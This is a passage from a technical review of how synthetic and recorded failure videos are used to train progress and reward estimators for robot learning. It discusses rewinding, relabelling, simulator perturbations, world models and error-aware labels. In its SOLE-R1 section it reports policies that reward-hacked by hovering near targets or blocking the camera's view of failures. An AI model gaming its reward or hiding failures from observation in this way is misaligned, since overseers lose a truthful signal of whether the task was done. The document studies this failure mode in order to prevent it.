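Cutting a successful video short produces an example of an unfinished task. This adds almost nothing when training an estimator like ReWiND's, because the ordinary loss already compares the prediction for every opening stretch $o_{1:t}$ of a demonstration with $t/T$. For example, the loss for a ten-frame video already includes a term for its first six frames, with a target of 0.6.

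Cutting matters more for models that give one score to a whole video. Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, train such a model to grade the final state of an attempt from 1 to 5:

| Score | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the goal has changed |
| 2 | A small change towards the goal, but not enough |
| 3 | Good progress, but at least one major requirement is unmet |
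| 4 | Right except for one minor requirement |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

They chose five levels after an experiment with simulated tasks. Policies learned about as fast from a five-level score as from a continuous one, and faster than from a learned yes-or-no judgment of success. Five levels are also easier for people to apply consistently.

Most of their videos come from Open-X, the public collection that ReWiND also uses. They took at most 1,200 episodes from each of its datasets and scored them all 5. A model trained on these alone could fit them perfectly by always answering 5. To get examples with lower scores, they cut the videos at fixed early, middle and late points and kept the instruction the same. A vision-language model then checked each clip against the rubric, and they discarded any clip whose score didn't fit it.

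This rubric avoids one fault of timestep labels, which change even while the demonstrator pauses. A clip that ends just before a two-second pause and one that ends just after it should get the same score, because the scene is the same.

Cut-off videos teach a model to recognize that a task is incomplete. But the robot performs the task correctly until the video ends, so the videos show no missed grasps, dropped cups or crumpled shirts. They most closely resemble failures in which a competent policy runs out of time.

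### The length shortcut

Cutting videos can also give the model a new shortcut. If the full demonstrations last 20 seconds, the clips last 5, 10 or 15 seconds, and the model receives one frame per second, it could learn that 20 frames mean success and fewer mean failure, without using the images. That rule would fail on real rollouts, where failures tend to run to the time limit and successes end early.

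The usual remedy is to give the model the same number of frames regardless of duration. Robometer samples eight evenly spaced frames between a random start and end point in a recording, so the number of frames carries no information.

The spacing between frames still gives some information about duration. Eight frames from a 20-second video are about 2.9 seconds apart, while eight from a 10-second clip are about 1.4 seconds apart, so objects move less between frames in the shorter clip. A model could learn to use this cue, especially if all demonstrations of a task take about the same time. Random start and end points make the cue less reliable because short clips can then come from any part of a successful video, including the end. Full-length videos of real failures should also help, and RoboReward's training data includes some.

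### Unrelated videos with a target of zero

In most demonstration datasets, the robot follows the instruction in every video. If each scene also appears with only one task, the estimator can fit every label without using the instruction. It would then give a high score to a robot that puts the cup in the sink when the instruction was to put it on the shelf.

In ReWiND, Zhang and colleagues address this by pairing each instruction with an unrelated video $o^{\text{other}}$ and training the score towards zero at every frame:

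$$L_{\text{mismatch}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} R(o^{\text{other}}_{1:t}, z)^2 .$$

ReWiND tested its reward model by scoring videos of unseen simulated tasks against the instructions for all of those tasks. The model separated matching from mismatched pairs more clearly than the earlier reward models it was compared with.

Robometer uses the same zero target in its comparison pairs. It takes two videos with different instructions, keeps one instruction, and trains the model to prefer the video that matches it. In the previous section's ablation, removing these pairs also made Robometer worse at ranking attempts at the same task. Perhaps the pairs make the model attend to the objects named in the instruction, which helps in judging any attempt.

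A target of zero is crude because the early frames of a video can fit both the right instruction and the wrong one. If the instruction is to put the cup on the shelf and the video shows the robot putting it in the sink, the first few seconds of reaching, grasping and lifting are the same in both tasks. The estimator is trained to give these frames a rising score when the video is paired with its own instruction and zero when it is paired with the other. If the two tasks share a scene, the training data will also contain near-identical frames that have the same instruction but different targets, and training with squared error moves the score towards the average of those targets.

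Random pairing rarely causes this conflict, because two videos from a large collection usually show different rooms and objects. But those differences also make mismatches easy to detect. The model can reject a video paired with the shelf instruction just because it shows no cup, and so learn little about what the robot did with the objects.

### Changing the instruction instead of the video

Lee and colleagues get harder mismatches by keeping the video and writing new instructions for it, a method they call counterfactual relabelling. It has three steps:

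1. A vision-language model describes a successful video in detail.
2. A language model uses the description to write commands that the same video would fulfil only partly or not at all, each with a score from the rubric.
3. A vision-language model checks each command against the video and rejects it if it makes no sense in the scene or if the score is wrong.

One of Lee and colleagues' videos shows a robot putting a pepper into a pot on a stove. The video gets partial credit for the command to put the pepper on the shelf, because the robot did move the pepper, but none for the command to clean the pot. The pepper, the pot and the stove are all in view, so the model can't reject either command by looking for missing objects. The chain of models is too slow to score attempts during reinforcement learning, so they use it only to label data for a smaller model that is fast enough.

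The dataset includes the cut-off clips, the relabelled videos and real attempts from RoboArena, a collection of policy tests that people scored by hand. In total, it has 45,072 training examples, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. The test set, RoboRewardBench, covers 14 types of robot and uses task descriptions that don't appear in the training data. An annotator checked whether the video in each test example justified its score, and the researchers discarded the examples that failed. This makes the test labels more trustworthy, but it probably also removes many borderline cases. The synthetic training labels had only the automatic check.

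The main measure is the average distance between the predicted and correct scores, in rubric levels. The larger RoboReward model, with 8 billion parameters, had the lowest error of 22 models at 0.665, just ahead of GPT-5 mini at 0.691. Lee and colleagues ran their ablation on the smaller, 4-billion-parameter model. The last row shows the starting model, before any of this training.

| Training data | Error, whole benchmark | Error, RoboArena |
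|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No cut-off clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No cut-off clips or relabelled videos | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| No RoboReward training | 1.032 | 0.929 |

Without the synthetic negatives, training raised the error on the whole benchmark from 1.032 to 1.450, probably because every Open-X video in that run had a score of 5, so the model learned to give a 5 to any video that resembled them. Relabelling alone brought the error down to 1.075, still slightly worse than no training, and adding the clips brought it down to 0.845. Lee and colleagues didn't test the clips without relabelling, so it is unclear how much the clips would help on their own.

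These gains are little evidence of how well the model handles real failures. The same pipeline produced the negatives for most of the benchmark, so a model trained on cut-off and relabelled videos is tested mostly on the kinds of negatives it saw in training. RoboArena supplies 1,000 of the 2,831 test episodes, but the overall error is an average over subsets, and RoboArena's weight in it is only about 5%, judging by the published figures.

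The synthetic negatives made no noticeable difference on the RoboArena episodes, which include the real failures. The three trained versions had errors between 0.797 and 0.813, and the one without synthetic negatives did slightly better than the other two. All three had also trained on real RoboArena attempts, so the result suggests that edited videos add little once a model has real failures from the same robot platform. Edited videos are meant for cases where no real failures are available, and measuring how much they help there would take a version trained on edited videos alone.

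### The wrong task is different from lost work

An estimator can handle mismatched instructions perfectly and still miss every setback. Consider one that first decides whether the video shows the right task and then counts frames:

$$R(o_{1:t}, z) = \begin{cases} t/T & \text{if the video matches the instruction,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If all demonstrations have the same length, this estimator has zero loss on both matched and mismatched videos. Yet when a robot drops the cup on its way to the correct shelf, the video still matches the instruction, and the score keeps rising. Scores for mismatched videos are low from the start, so no training video has a falling score.

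ReWiND's ablation fits this argument, since the version without rewinding ranked rollouts much worse even though it still trained on mismatched videos. Mismatched instructions can teach a reward model to withhold reward from a policy that picks up the wrong object or takes it to the wrong place. RoboReward's relabelled videos teach this more precisely because their labels give partial credit, but like the mismatched videos, they show only competent work.

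### Steps in the wrong order

Sometimes every step belongs to the task but the steps are in the wrong order. A robot that has to put something in a drawer could open the drawer and close it again before placing the object, ending with a scene that looks finished. *RoboLongR* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) makes negative examples for this case by cutting a demonstration into segments and swapping two neighbouring ones, so that opening, placing and closing becomes opening, closing and placing. The labels stay the same up to the first displaced frame and are zero from then on.

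A model could recognize the edited clips by the joins between segments. Chen and colleagues therefore also make clips in which they replace a segment with the matching one from another demonstration and keep the normal labels. This way, a visible join doesn't always mean failure, although they acknowledge that the joins in the two kinds of clip aren't exactly alike.

Policies trained on RoboLongR's rewards beat the strongest alternative by 9.2 percentage points on average over 18 simulated tasks, and by 14.2 points on the nine with the strictest prerequisites. The larger lead on tasks where order matters most is consistent with the swapped segments helping. But the system's memory for earlier steps and its reward corrections during training could also produce this pattern.

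The main risk is that many tasks can be done in more than one order. If a robot has to put away a cup and a plate, swapping the two is equally good, but training on the zero labels makes the estimator reject the swapped order. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the zeros can also penalize recoveries, such as reopening a drawer that the robot closed too soon. The RoboValue benchmark can detect the first problem because Liu and colleagues include recordings that complete a task in different valid orders and check whether each step receives the same gain in all of them.

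## Perturbed rollouts in simulators and world models

Reversed, paused and cut-off clips reuse frames from successful demonstrations, so they cannot show an arm next to the shelf while the cup lies on the table. Simulators can generate such scenes. If the robot's actions change halfway through a simulated demonstration, the physics engine computes the resulting motion, such as the cup slipping, falling and rolling away. The video runs forwards throughout, unlike a reversed clip.

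### How SOLE-R1 generates failures

Schroeder and colleagues rely heavily on this method for SOLE-R1. About 82% of its 1.2 million progress examples come from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen in which a robot moves objects, opens and closes doors and drawers, and switches a microwave on and off. They turn a successful demonstration into an imperfect one in three steps:

1. Pick one or more moments $q$, anywhere in the demonstration.
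2. At each of these moments, have the robot carry out $w$ actions drawn at random from its full range.
3. Either stop there, which leaves a failed attempt, or guide the robot back to a later state of the demonstration.

The way back is a straight line. If $s_{\text{off}}$ is the state after the random actions and $s_{q+h}$ is the demonstration's state $h$ steps after $q$, the $z$-th of $n$ return steps is

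$$s_z = \left(1 - \frac{z}{n}\right) s_{\text{off}} + \frac{z}{n}\, s_{q+h} .$$

This gives a sensible recovery if the arm strayed while reaching for the cup or while holding it. If the arm dropped the cup, it is less clear what should move along the straight line. Moving only the arm would leave the cup on the table, while moving the cup as well would make it float back into the gripper. A realistic recovery would need a second grasp, which interpolation doesn't provide.

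### Turning distances into labels

The progress labels come from two distances that the simulator can measure exactly. The first, $d^{\text{grip}}_t$, adds up the distances between contact points on the gripper and on the object. The second, $d^{\text{goal}}_t$, is the distance from the object to its goal. Schroeder and colleagues combine them with a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, which they choose for each task, and then flip and rescale the result:

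$$y_t = (1-\beta)\, d^{\text{grip}}_t + \beta\, d^{\text{goal}}_t, \qquad v_t = \frac{\max(y) - y_t}{\max(y) - \min(y)} .$$

The label $v_t$ is 0 when the combined distance is largest and 1 when it is smallest.

Suppose a cup starts 60 cm from its place on the shelf, the gripper starts 40 cm from the cup, and $\beta$ is 0.5. On the way to the shelf, random actions carry the cup 20 cm in the wrong direction, and then the robot rejoins the demonstration.

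| Moment | Gripper to cup | Cup to goal | $y_t$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40 cm | 60 cm | 50 | 0 |
| Cup grasped | 0 cm | 60 cm | 30 | 0.4 |
| Cup carried most of the way | 0 cm | 20 cm | 10 | 0.8 |
| After the random actions | 0 cm | 40 cm | 20 | 0.6 |
| Back on the demonstrated path | 0 cm | 10 cm | 5 | 0.9 |
| Cup on the shelf | 0 cm | 0 cm | 0 | 1.0 |

The label falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and then rises again. Unlike in a rewound clip, the speed of the fall depends on how fast the cup moves away.

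Suppose instead that the random actions open the gripper. The cup ends up 50 cm from its goal and 20 cm from the gripper, and the attempt stops there. The combined distance is 35, which gives a label of 0.3 on the scale used in the table. Read literally, though, the formula uses each trajectory's own maximum and minimum. The smallest distance in the failed attempt is 10, just before the drop, so that moment would get a label of 1.0 and the state after the drop would get 0.38. An estimator trained on such labels would learn that holding a cup 20 cm from the shelf completes the task.

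Schroeder and colleagues write that the rescaling makes labels comparable across trajectories. That would be true if both extremes came from the original demonstration. The label could then fall below zero when the robot knocks the cup further away than it was at the start, and SOLE-R1's output scale of −100 to 100 allows negative values.

Distance to the goal is also a poor measure of progress when the task requires a detour. Suppose a robot is holding a cup and has to put it in a closed drawer. It must set the cup down, open the drawer and pick the cup up again. When it lets go of the cup and reaches for the drawer, the distance between gripper and cup increases, so the progress label falls even though the robot is acting correctly. The label also falls at the end of an ordinary placement if the gripper backs away from the cup. Ending the recording at release would avoid the problem in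 ordinary placements, but the drawer task would need a separate distance for each stage.

SOLE-R1 also trains on reasoning text generated from the two distances. A template turns the changes in distance into a sentence, for example that the gripper got closer while the object stayed put, and a vision-language model then varies the wording. These explanations therefore describe measured changes, unlike the explanations for real video.

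### Mistakes near the end of a task

Schroeder and colleagues spread the failures evenly over the stages of each task. For picking up an object and placing it elsewhere, they distinguish seven levels, from failing to approach the object to placing it at the target, with about 14% of the trajectories at each level. They found that this even split led to fewer overoptimistic scores than a mixture of mostly near-expert attempts, but they give no figures.

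Late mistakes are more useful than early ones because they produce near-successes. If the robot goes wrong in the first second, the arm moves around far from any object, and almost any estimator will give it a low score. But when the robot drops the cup just before the shelf, most of the video still matches a success, including the arm's final position, so the estimator can fit the labels only by using the cup's position. A policy in training is also likely to reach such states, because a flawed estimator tends to give them high rewards.

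Some near-successes, however, get unsuitable labels. Schroeder and colleagues hope that the deviations will teach the model to distinguish an object lined up with its target from one the robot has released there. But in their formula, both distances are zero when the gripper holds the cup in its final position, so the label reaches 1.0 before the release.

### Removing the simulated deviations

Schroeder and colleagues trained a version of SOLE-R1 without the deviations but with the reversed segments, to test what simulated mistakes add to edited video. They used each version as the only source of reward for robots learning 40 tasks from scratch, and compared the progress the model predicted with the success the robots achieved.

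Without the deviations, substantially more tasks ended in reward hacking, where a policy earns high rewards without doing the task. The policies learned to hover near the target, line up with it or block the camera's view of the failure. We would expect this from an estimator that had never been trained on a near-success. Schroeder and colleagues report the result in words and in a plot, but they don't measure how accurately the two versions of the estimator score a fixed set of failed attempts, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

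Some of the benefit may again come from variety. Another version, trained without general data on spatial relations and changes between images, also showed more reward hacking, although those data aren't about failed robot attempts.

Even the full model makes some of these mistakes. The researchers manually reviewed 100 rollouts from SOLE-R1 and three general-purpose models. They attributed 15% of SOLE-R1's failures to misleading cues, such as a gripper near a handle, and 9% to hallucinated success, compared with 42% for GPT-5. The largest share, 34%, came from missing brief events, such as the first contact with an object.

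### Choosing the failure in advance

Random actions leave the type of failure to chance. Fang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *DenseReward*, instead plan each failure. Their simulated robot reaches for an object, grasps it, lifts it, moves it and places it in a container, and a motion planner computes the path. To cause a particular failure, they change one part of the plan:

| Type | Change | Progress label | Episodes |
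|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | Turn off collision avoidance | Rises until the collision, then decays | 2,511 |
| Miss | Shift the grasp target | Rises until the gripper closes on air, then decays | 2,603 |
| Fall | Add random rotations while carrying | Rises until the drop, then decays | 2,295 |
| Jitter | Add small random joint movements throughout | Rises, but on a reduced scale | 2,514 |
| Recovery | Cause a collision, then plan a new path | Drops at the collision, then rises again | 255 |

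Another 2,303 episodes are ordinary successes. The recoveries are more realistic than interpolated ones because the planner finds a new path from wherever the robot ended up, but they make up only 2% of the simulated episodes.

These labels follow a different convention from SOLE-R1's. After a missed grasp, the gripper is still next to the object, so SOLE-R1's distances barely change and its label stays high. Fang and colleagues let the label decay, which discourages a policy from lingering after a miss but also records a loss of progress when the miss hasn't undone any work. Their jitter label combines progress with quality of movement, so a shaky robot that completes the task gets less credit than a smooth one.

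Adding failures reduced the average error of the predicted labels from 0.131 to 0.081. The test set contains the same types of failure, with labels made by the same rules, so a model never trained on a decaying label was bound to do worse. Failed episodes also make up more than half of the full dataset, so removing them probably left much less training data.

### Perturbations that do not cause a failure

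A perturbed robot may still succeed. For example, a gripper that aims slightly off-centre can still pick up the cup. If the training data label this attempt a failure, the estimator learns to give low scores to successful behaviour. Fang and colleagues therefore check each episode against the simulator. In a "miss", for instance, the object must have barely moved, and in a "fall", the robot must first have held it well above the table. They discard any episode that fails its check and try again.

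*World Models Dream of Success* studies models that predict what will happen if a robot takes certain actions. Some also predict a value, which is high if the actions should lead to success. To create training data, the researchers copied a successful demonstration up to a chosen moment, then changed the remaining actions at several levels of severity, for instance by releasing the object early or tilting the wrist. They ran each version in a simulator. Of 822 perturbed attempts, 580 still succeeded and 242 failed.

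With the true outcomes as labels, the trained model gave successful actions an average value of 0.58 and failing ones 0.30, a gap of 0.28. When the researchers labeled all 822 attempts as failures, the model gave both kinds of action lower values. The average for successful actions fell to 0.15 and the gap to 0.10. Leaving out the successful perturbed attempts also narrowed the gap, to 0.15, although results varied between training runs. These attempts apparently help the model distinguish harmless errors from harmful ones.

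Branching from a shared starting point also removes many of the irrelevant differences that a progress estimator might otherwise use to tell failures from successes. The successful and failed attempts are identical until the actions change, so the estimator can't infer the outcome from the room, the objects or the early movements.

### From simulated to real video

SOLE-R1's random deviations appear only in simulated video, while its real training video has only reversed segments. The published tests on real video don't show whether what the model learns from the simulated deviations carries over. On 1,000 real recordings from 50 datasets, SOLE-R1's scores followed the time order of the frames better than those of the prompted general-purpose model that Ma and colleagues introduced. On Bridge, one of the larger datasets, the value-order correlation (VOC) was 0.70 compared with 0.48. But VOC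 doesn't test setbacks, and SOLE-R1 had trained on real video from some of the same datasets, including Bridge. A better test would use recordings of real failures to compare versions of SOLE-R1 trained with and without the deviations.

DenseReward's results suggest that accuracy falls sharply on real robot data. Its average error was between 0.04 and 0.08 on three simulated sources but 0.26 on DROID, a collection of recordings from real robot arms, even though about half of the dataset's 2,986 DROID episodes are real failures. If the correct labels were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always predicted 0.5 would have an average error of 0.25. The other models tested had errors of about 0.5 on DROID, but Fang and colleagues had not trained them on these labels.

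Part of the difficulty is that nobody can compute the same labels for real video. Zhang and colleagues note in their survey that the variables determining progress are usually noisy, incomplete or unavailable outside a simulator. The estimator therefore has to learn from exact labels on artificial images and then estimate progress in real ones.

The simulated tasks also limit which failures the estimator is trained on. SOLE-R1's training tasks involve rigid objects, doors, drawers and switches, so the training data still lacks failures such as broken cups and puddles.

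### Random errors and a policy's own errors

*Position* (Tian, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) argues that negatives made by perturbing successful attempts can't faithfully represent closed-loop failures, in which the robot keeps reacting to the results of its own mistakes. The paper directs this criticism at ReWiND, but it also applies to random actions in a simulator. For example, a trained policy that misses a fork may keep trying the same grasp, each time a little to the left. Random actions are very unlikely to produce this pattern.

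Random deviations also tend to cancel out. The distance they cover grows with the square root of the number of steps, so 16 random steps take the gripper about as far as four steps of the same typical size in one direction. A policy with a constant bias of that size moves it four times as far in 16 steps. Random deviations therefore represent trembling and accidental releases better than steady drift towards the wrong place.

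How much this matters depends on the policy. A robot that learns from scratch, as in SOLE-R1's experiments, begins with random actions, so its early mistakes should look much like the training data. A policy trained on demonstrations makes fewer and more systematic errors. Planned perturbations can imitate some of these errors, such as a grasp that is always a little off, but only if the researchers anticipate them.

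In *World Models Dream of Success*, a world model trained on 140 perturbed failures separated successes from failures better than one trained on 140 fresh failures by a policy, with the same successful examples and amount of training. The success–failure gap was 0.124 with the perturbed failures and 0.014 with the policy's. However, the test favoured the first model, because all 484 test failures came from the same kinds of perturbation as its training data. The paper cautions against concluding that policy failures are ineffective in general. The result may also not apply to progress estimators at all, because they observe the outcome, while these models have to predict it from the actions.

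The gains from training on perturbed attempts carried over only partly to other tasks. After training on such attempts from one set of simulated tasks, the model ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 74% of the time on that set, up from about 50%, which is chance. It reached 63% and 59% on two other sets and stayed at chance on a fourth.

### Failures generated by world models

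A world model is a network that generates video of what a camera would record if the robot took given actions. It can start from a real image, so the failed rollouts it generates look more like real video than a simulator's do, and nobody has to build a virtual copy of the scene.

However, most world models also learn from successful demonstrations, and can have the same bias as the estimators they are supposed to correct. *World Models Dream of Success* tested one on 71 action sequences that had failed on a real robot arm. By an automatic measure of image similarity, 65 of the predicted videos looked more like success than failure. In one example, the gripper let go of the cup, but the generated video showed it still holding on. The measure overcounted successes: human raters who watched 15 of the predictions counted 8 as successes, while the measure counted 13. Even the human count is a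 serious problem for a model meant to generate failures.

*Reinforcing Action Policies by Prophesying* (2025) reports a more encouraging result. Its world model was fine-tuned only on successes, yet it generated realistic failures in which the robot stopped short of the target or drifted away after contact. These findings are compatible because a model can show an arm stopping short just by following the commanded motion, whereas showing a cup slipping requires predicting how the gripper and cup interact.

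Simulated failures can also help here. *Beyond the Happy Path* (2026) trains world models on 62,125 simulated trajectories, of which only 85 are unperturbed. The rest shift or rotate the gripper or change when it closes.

In *FailureGen*, Santhosh, Sathe and Jhunjhunwala (2026) start from real failures instead. They fine-tune a world model on successful and failed attempts at an industrial task, in which a two-armed robot picks up a reel of components, passes it from one arm to the other and stacks it. They then transfer the arm movements from a recorded failure to the opening scene of a successful attempt, and the model generates the rest of the clip. Because the same movement can have a different result in a new scene, they label each clip by the outcome it shows, not the one they intended. From 108 candidates they obtained 75 failure clips, 69 of which showed the intended type of failure.

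The researchers used these clips to train a failure detector. Together with 66 real episodes, the clips raised the number of failures it caught on new recordings from 28 to 33 out of 36, and reduced false alarms from 5 to 0 in 41 clean episodes. The test used real video, so the detector can't have succeeded just by recognizing generated images. But the evaluation is small, and they call it preliminary.

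None of these projects trains a progress estimator on generated failures. That would require progress labels, and a generated video doesn't include the object positions needed to calculate them. Santhosh and colleagues label the start and end of each failure, which would show when the score should fall but not by how much.

Generated video can also be physically wrong, which is hard to check because no recording exists of what the changed actions would really have done. *DreamTrue* (2026) trains a model to penalize visible defects in generated video, using clips in which annotators marked such defects. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) scores whether the motion matches the commanded action and whether the contacts and object movements are plausible. Neither method guarantees that the outcome is correct, since a cup that stays in the gripper looks plausible even if it should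 have fallen.

When a world model wrongly predicts that a cup stays in the gripper, the error does less harm to a progress estimator than to a policy. The video is still a valid example of a held cup if its label describes what it shows. Visible defects are more dangerous. If cups melt or vanish only in generated failures, the estimator can learn to detect failure from these defects, which are absent from real failures. Adding generated successes with similar defects would make the defects less predictive of failure.

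## Recorded mistakes with frame-by-frame labels

Recordings of real mistakes avoid the main weaknesses of reversed and simulated video, because the physics is right, the images come from a real camera, and the video runs forwards. However, they are hard to label. A simulator can measure how far a dropped cup is from the shelf, but with a recording, someone has to decide how much progress the drop undid.

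### A dataset of mistakes and recoveries

Wang and colleagues built the ReSTEP dataset to provide such recordings. It has 3,156 episodes, or about 15.7 hours, of a two-armed robot doing two logistics tasks. In one, it turns a parcel label side up and pushes it away. In the other, it takes a medicine bottle from a bin, shows its QR code to a camera and places it in a basket. Annotators marked the stages of each task and the start and end of each mistake, such as an empty grasp or a dropped bottle. Wang and colleagues keep recordings with mistakes in the training data, which Chen and colleagues did not do for SARM.

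Only 263 of the episodes contain a mistake, and 179 of these are bottle episodes in which a person supervised a policy. Of the 244 supervised bottle episodes, 73% contain a mistake, compared with 7% of the bottle episodes in which an operator controlled the robot throughout. Supervising an imperfect policy is therefore a much faster way to collect mistakes.

Every episode in ReSTEP ends in success, including those with mistakes. An estimator trained on it therefore gets examples of setbacks followed by recovery, but none of permanent failure, such as a bottle rolling out of reach. It also gets no examples in which its score should stay low until the end.

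### Computing a target from the marked frames

A fixed rule computes progress labels from the annotators' marks. These labels, called error-aware targets, fall during a marked mistake. As in SARM, each stage covers a fixed range of progress, and the target rises linearly through that range when there is no mistake.

Suppose a mistake lasts $L$ frames. Let $v$ be the target just before it and $\alpha$ the amount by which the target had been rising per frame. During the mistake, the target falls in each frame by

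$$\beta = \min\left(\alpha,\ \frac{v}{L}\right).$$

The second term only prevents the target from going below zero. After the mistake, the target rises in a straight line to the stage's end value $B$. If $n$ frames of the stage remain, the new slope is

$$\alpha^{+} = \frac{B - (v - \beta L)}{n}.$$

Take a stage that runs from 0.4 to 0.8 over 100 frames, with a 20-frame mistake that begins when the target reaches 0.6:

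| Frames | What happens | Target | Change per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | Normal work | 0.40 to 0.60 | +0.0040 |
| 50–70 | Mistake | 0.60 to 0.52 | −0.0040 |
| 70–100 | Recovery and the rest of the stage | 0.52 to 0.80 | +0.0093 |

The target correctly falls during a mistake, but the size of the fall depends on the earlier pace and the length of the mistake, not on how much work the robot lost. At this pace, a 20-frame mistake lowers the target by 0.08 whether the robot drops the bottle back into the bin and has to repeat the whole grasp, or closes its gripper on air and loses nothing.

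The labels can also conflict with those of other recordings. After a drop, the bottle is back in the bin and the scene looks much as it did at the start of the stage, but the target in this recording is now 0.52 rather than 0.40. An estimator that uses only the image will predict a value between the two. One that uses the history can fit both labels, but only by predicting more progress for a dropped bottle than for one the robot hasn't touched.

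In the example, the target also rises more than twice as fast after the mistake as before it, so a policy would get more reward per frame for redoing the work than for doing it the first time. Dropping the bottle on purpose wouldn't increase the total reward, because the changes over the stage add up to 0.4 either way.

### Resetting the current stage

*Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) also divides each task into stages, but its target falls at once when there is a physical failure, such as the robot dropping a screw. The target returns to the stage's start value, so the robot keeps full credit for earlier stages, and it stays there until the robot begins to recover. Annotators separately label clumsy work without a physical failure, such as holding a screw at the wrong angle. During clumsy work, the target rises 20 times more slowly than during normal work in the same attempt.

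In one of their recordings, a robot is assembling a model airplane. It has finished six of nine stages and is inserting a screw when the screw slips. The robot picks up the drill anyway, holds it to the empty hole and puts it back before it returns to the screw. The table compares Grana's target with the one that ReSTEP's rule would give, if every stage counts for a ninth of the task:

| Time | What happens | Grana's target | ReSTEP's rule |
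|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The robot starts on the screw | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 8.3 s | The screw is about to slip | 0.764 | 0.692 |
| 8.4 s | The screw has slipped | 0.667 | 0.691 |
| 27.3 s | The recovery is about to begin | 0.667 | 0.635 |
| 37.2 s | The screw is in | 0.778 | 0.778 |

ReSTEP's rule gives a lower target even before the slip because it initially spreads the stage's progress over all 37 seconds. The target barely changes when the screw slips, but it keeps falling for 19 seconds and ends below 0.667, as if a finished stage had been undone. This can happen whenever a mistake lasts longer than the normal work before it in the stage. It is probably uncommon in ReSTEP itself, where marked mistakes in the bottle task average just under two seconds. Cao and colleagues make a similar objection to an earlier method that adds up small positive and negative steps.

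Grana's reset can be wrong too. It assumes that finished stages stay finished, which is false if the falling screw knocks off a wing. It also removes all progress in the current stage, even when part of the work survives, as when a robot drops its cloth after wiping three quarters of a table. Dividing the task into smaller stages reduces this problem but gives annotators more boundaries to mark. The rule also needs two constants: a cap on the progress of a failed attempt, and the shortest time needed to reach that cap. For the screw, Cao and colleagues set them by comparing successful demonstrations with failures they caused on purpose.

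They also trained Robometer with its original targets and with their own, to test whether such labels help a different estimator. For each marked failure, they checked whether the score fell within three seconds to below both its value before the failure and its value at a later moment of good execution. They also checked how often a moment of good execution scored higher than a moment of poor execution from the same stage of another recording.

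| Robometer's training targets | Dips at failures, airplane | Dips at failures, toy car | Good above poor, airplane | Good above poor, toy car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.7% | 49.3% | 63.9% | 76.0% |
| Error-aware | 70.2% | 84.9% | 83.8% | 87.0% |

A pure clock would score 0% on the dip test, but random scores would get about 60%. The models gave about one score per second, so the test checks whether the lowest of about three scores in the three-second window is below both comparison scores. With its original targets, Robometer was therefore no better than chance at dipping when something went wrong. The error-aware targets raised it above chance, clearly so on the car. The other measure also improved on both tasks, but it is based on only 12 moments of poor execution per task.

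### Two-peaked predictions after a setback

Even with good labels, an image may not show how far along the task is. An image of a bottle in the bin could come from before the first grasp or from just after a drop, and ReSTEP's rule assigns these moments different targets. An estimator that outputs a single number must output a compromise between them.

REMORA, the estimator that Wang and colleagues train on ReSTEP, outputs a probability for each of 201 progress values between 0 and 1. When two values are plausible, the probabilities form two peaks. Suppose REMORA gives a 55% chance to progress of about 0.2 and a 45% chance to about 0.6. The average is 0.38, which is wrong whether the true progress is 0.2 or 0.6. The median is about 0.2, but it jumps to about 0.6 if slightly more than five percentage points of probability move from the lower peak to the higher one.

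REMORA therefore chooses the peak closest to its previous estimate. If $\mathcal{P}_t$ is the set of progress values at which the probabilities peak, then

$$\hat{y}_t = \arg\min_{z \in \mathcal{P}_t} |z - \hat{y}_{t-1}| .$$

If the previous estimate was 0.58, the new one is 0.6, even though the other peak is larger. The estimate can still fall during a mistake, because the nearest peak can move down or disappear.

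The drawback is that an estimate on the wrong peak stays there as long as that peak remains. The method suits targets that fall gradually, as ReSTEP's do, because the peak can move down with them. When targets drop suddenly, as Grana's do, the nearest peak just after a failure might well be the outdated one.

Wang and colleagues compared choosing the nearest peak with taking the median, using the same trained network for both. On the bottle task, choosing the nearest peak reduced the average error by 45.3%, from 0.060 to 0.033, and raised the rank correlation between predictions and targets from 0.870 to 0.959. On the parcel task, the median did very slightly better. The researchers point out that only one of the 196 parcel test episodes contains a mistake, compared with 25 of the 120 bottle episodes, so choosing the nearest peak may be most useful in episodes that contain mistakes.

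It probably also helps on clean episodes. If the whole gain on the bottle task came from the 25 episodes with mistakes, the average error in those episodes would have to fall by 0.13. That is a lot for mistakes that typically last two seconds, so some of the gain probably comes from normal stages that look alike. The experiment also doesn't show how much harm averaging does, since the alternative was a median.

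Better memory reduces the ambiguity. REMORA keeps a small summary of earlier images from each camera and updates it with every frame. On parcels, a version that received four frames from the last tenth of a second had an average error of 0.0149. Spreading the four frames over three seconds reduced this to 0.0114, and the running memory reduced it to 0.0110. Because the test set contains only one mistake, these figures mainly show that history helps to identify the current stage.

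### The comparison with SARM

Wang and colleagues also compared REMORA with SARM. Jerkiness here is the average error in how much the slope of the score changes from frame to frame, in thousandths:

| | REMORA, parcels | SARM, parcels | REMORA, bottles | SARM, bottles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.011 | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.035 |
| Rank correlation with the target | 0.999 | 0.988 | 0.959 | 0.978 |
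| Jerkiness | 4.2 | 12.9 | 5.7 | 16.6 |

REMORA is clearly smoother than SARM on both tasks and more accurate on parcels. On the bottle task, which has nearly all the mistakes, REMORA's average error is about 5% lower, but SARM's scores have a higher rank correlation with the targets. This correlation uses the order of the targets instead of the order of the frames, so an estimator gets credit when its score falls during a mistake.

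Wang and colleagues trained both models with the same error-aware targets, so their comparison tests the models. It doesn't show whether real mistakes are better training data than reversed video, which they criticize as physically implausible. A direct test would train one estimator twice, once with the recorded mistakes and once with rewound clips in their place, and compare the two versions on new mistakes.

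The test labels limit the comparison further because they come from the same rule as the training labels. If an estimator correctly scored a dropped bottle as undoing the whole grasp, its measured error would rise. Marked mistakes make up only about 3% of the frames assigned to a stage in the bottle task, so these averages mostly measure how well the models track normal work.

### Labelling relations instead of values

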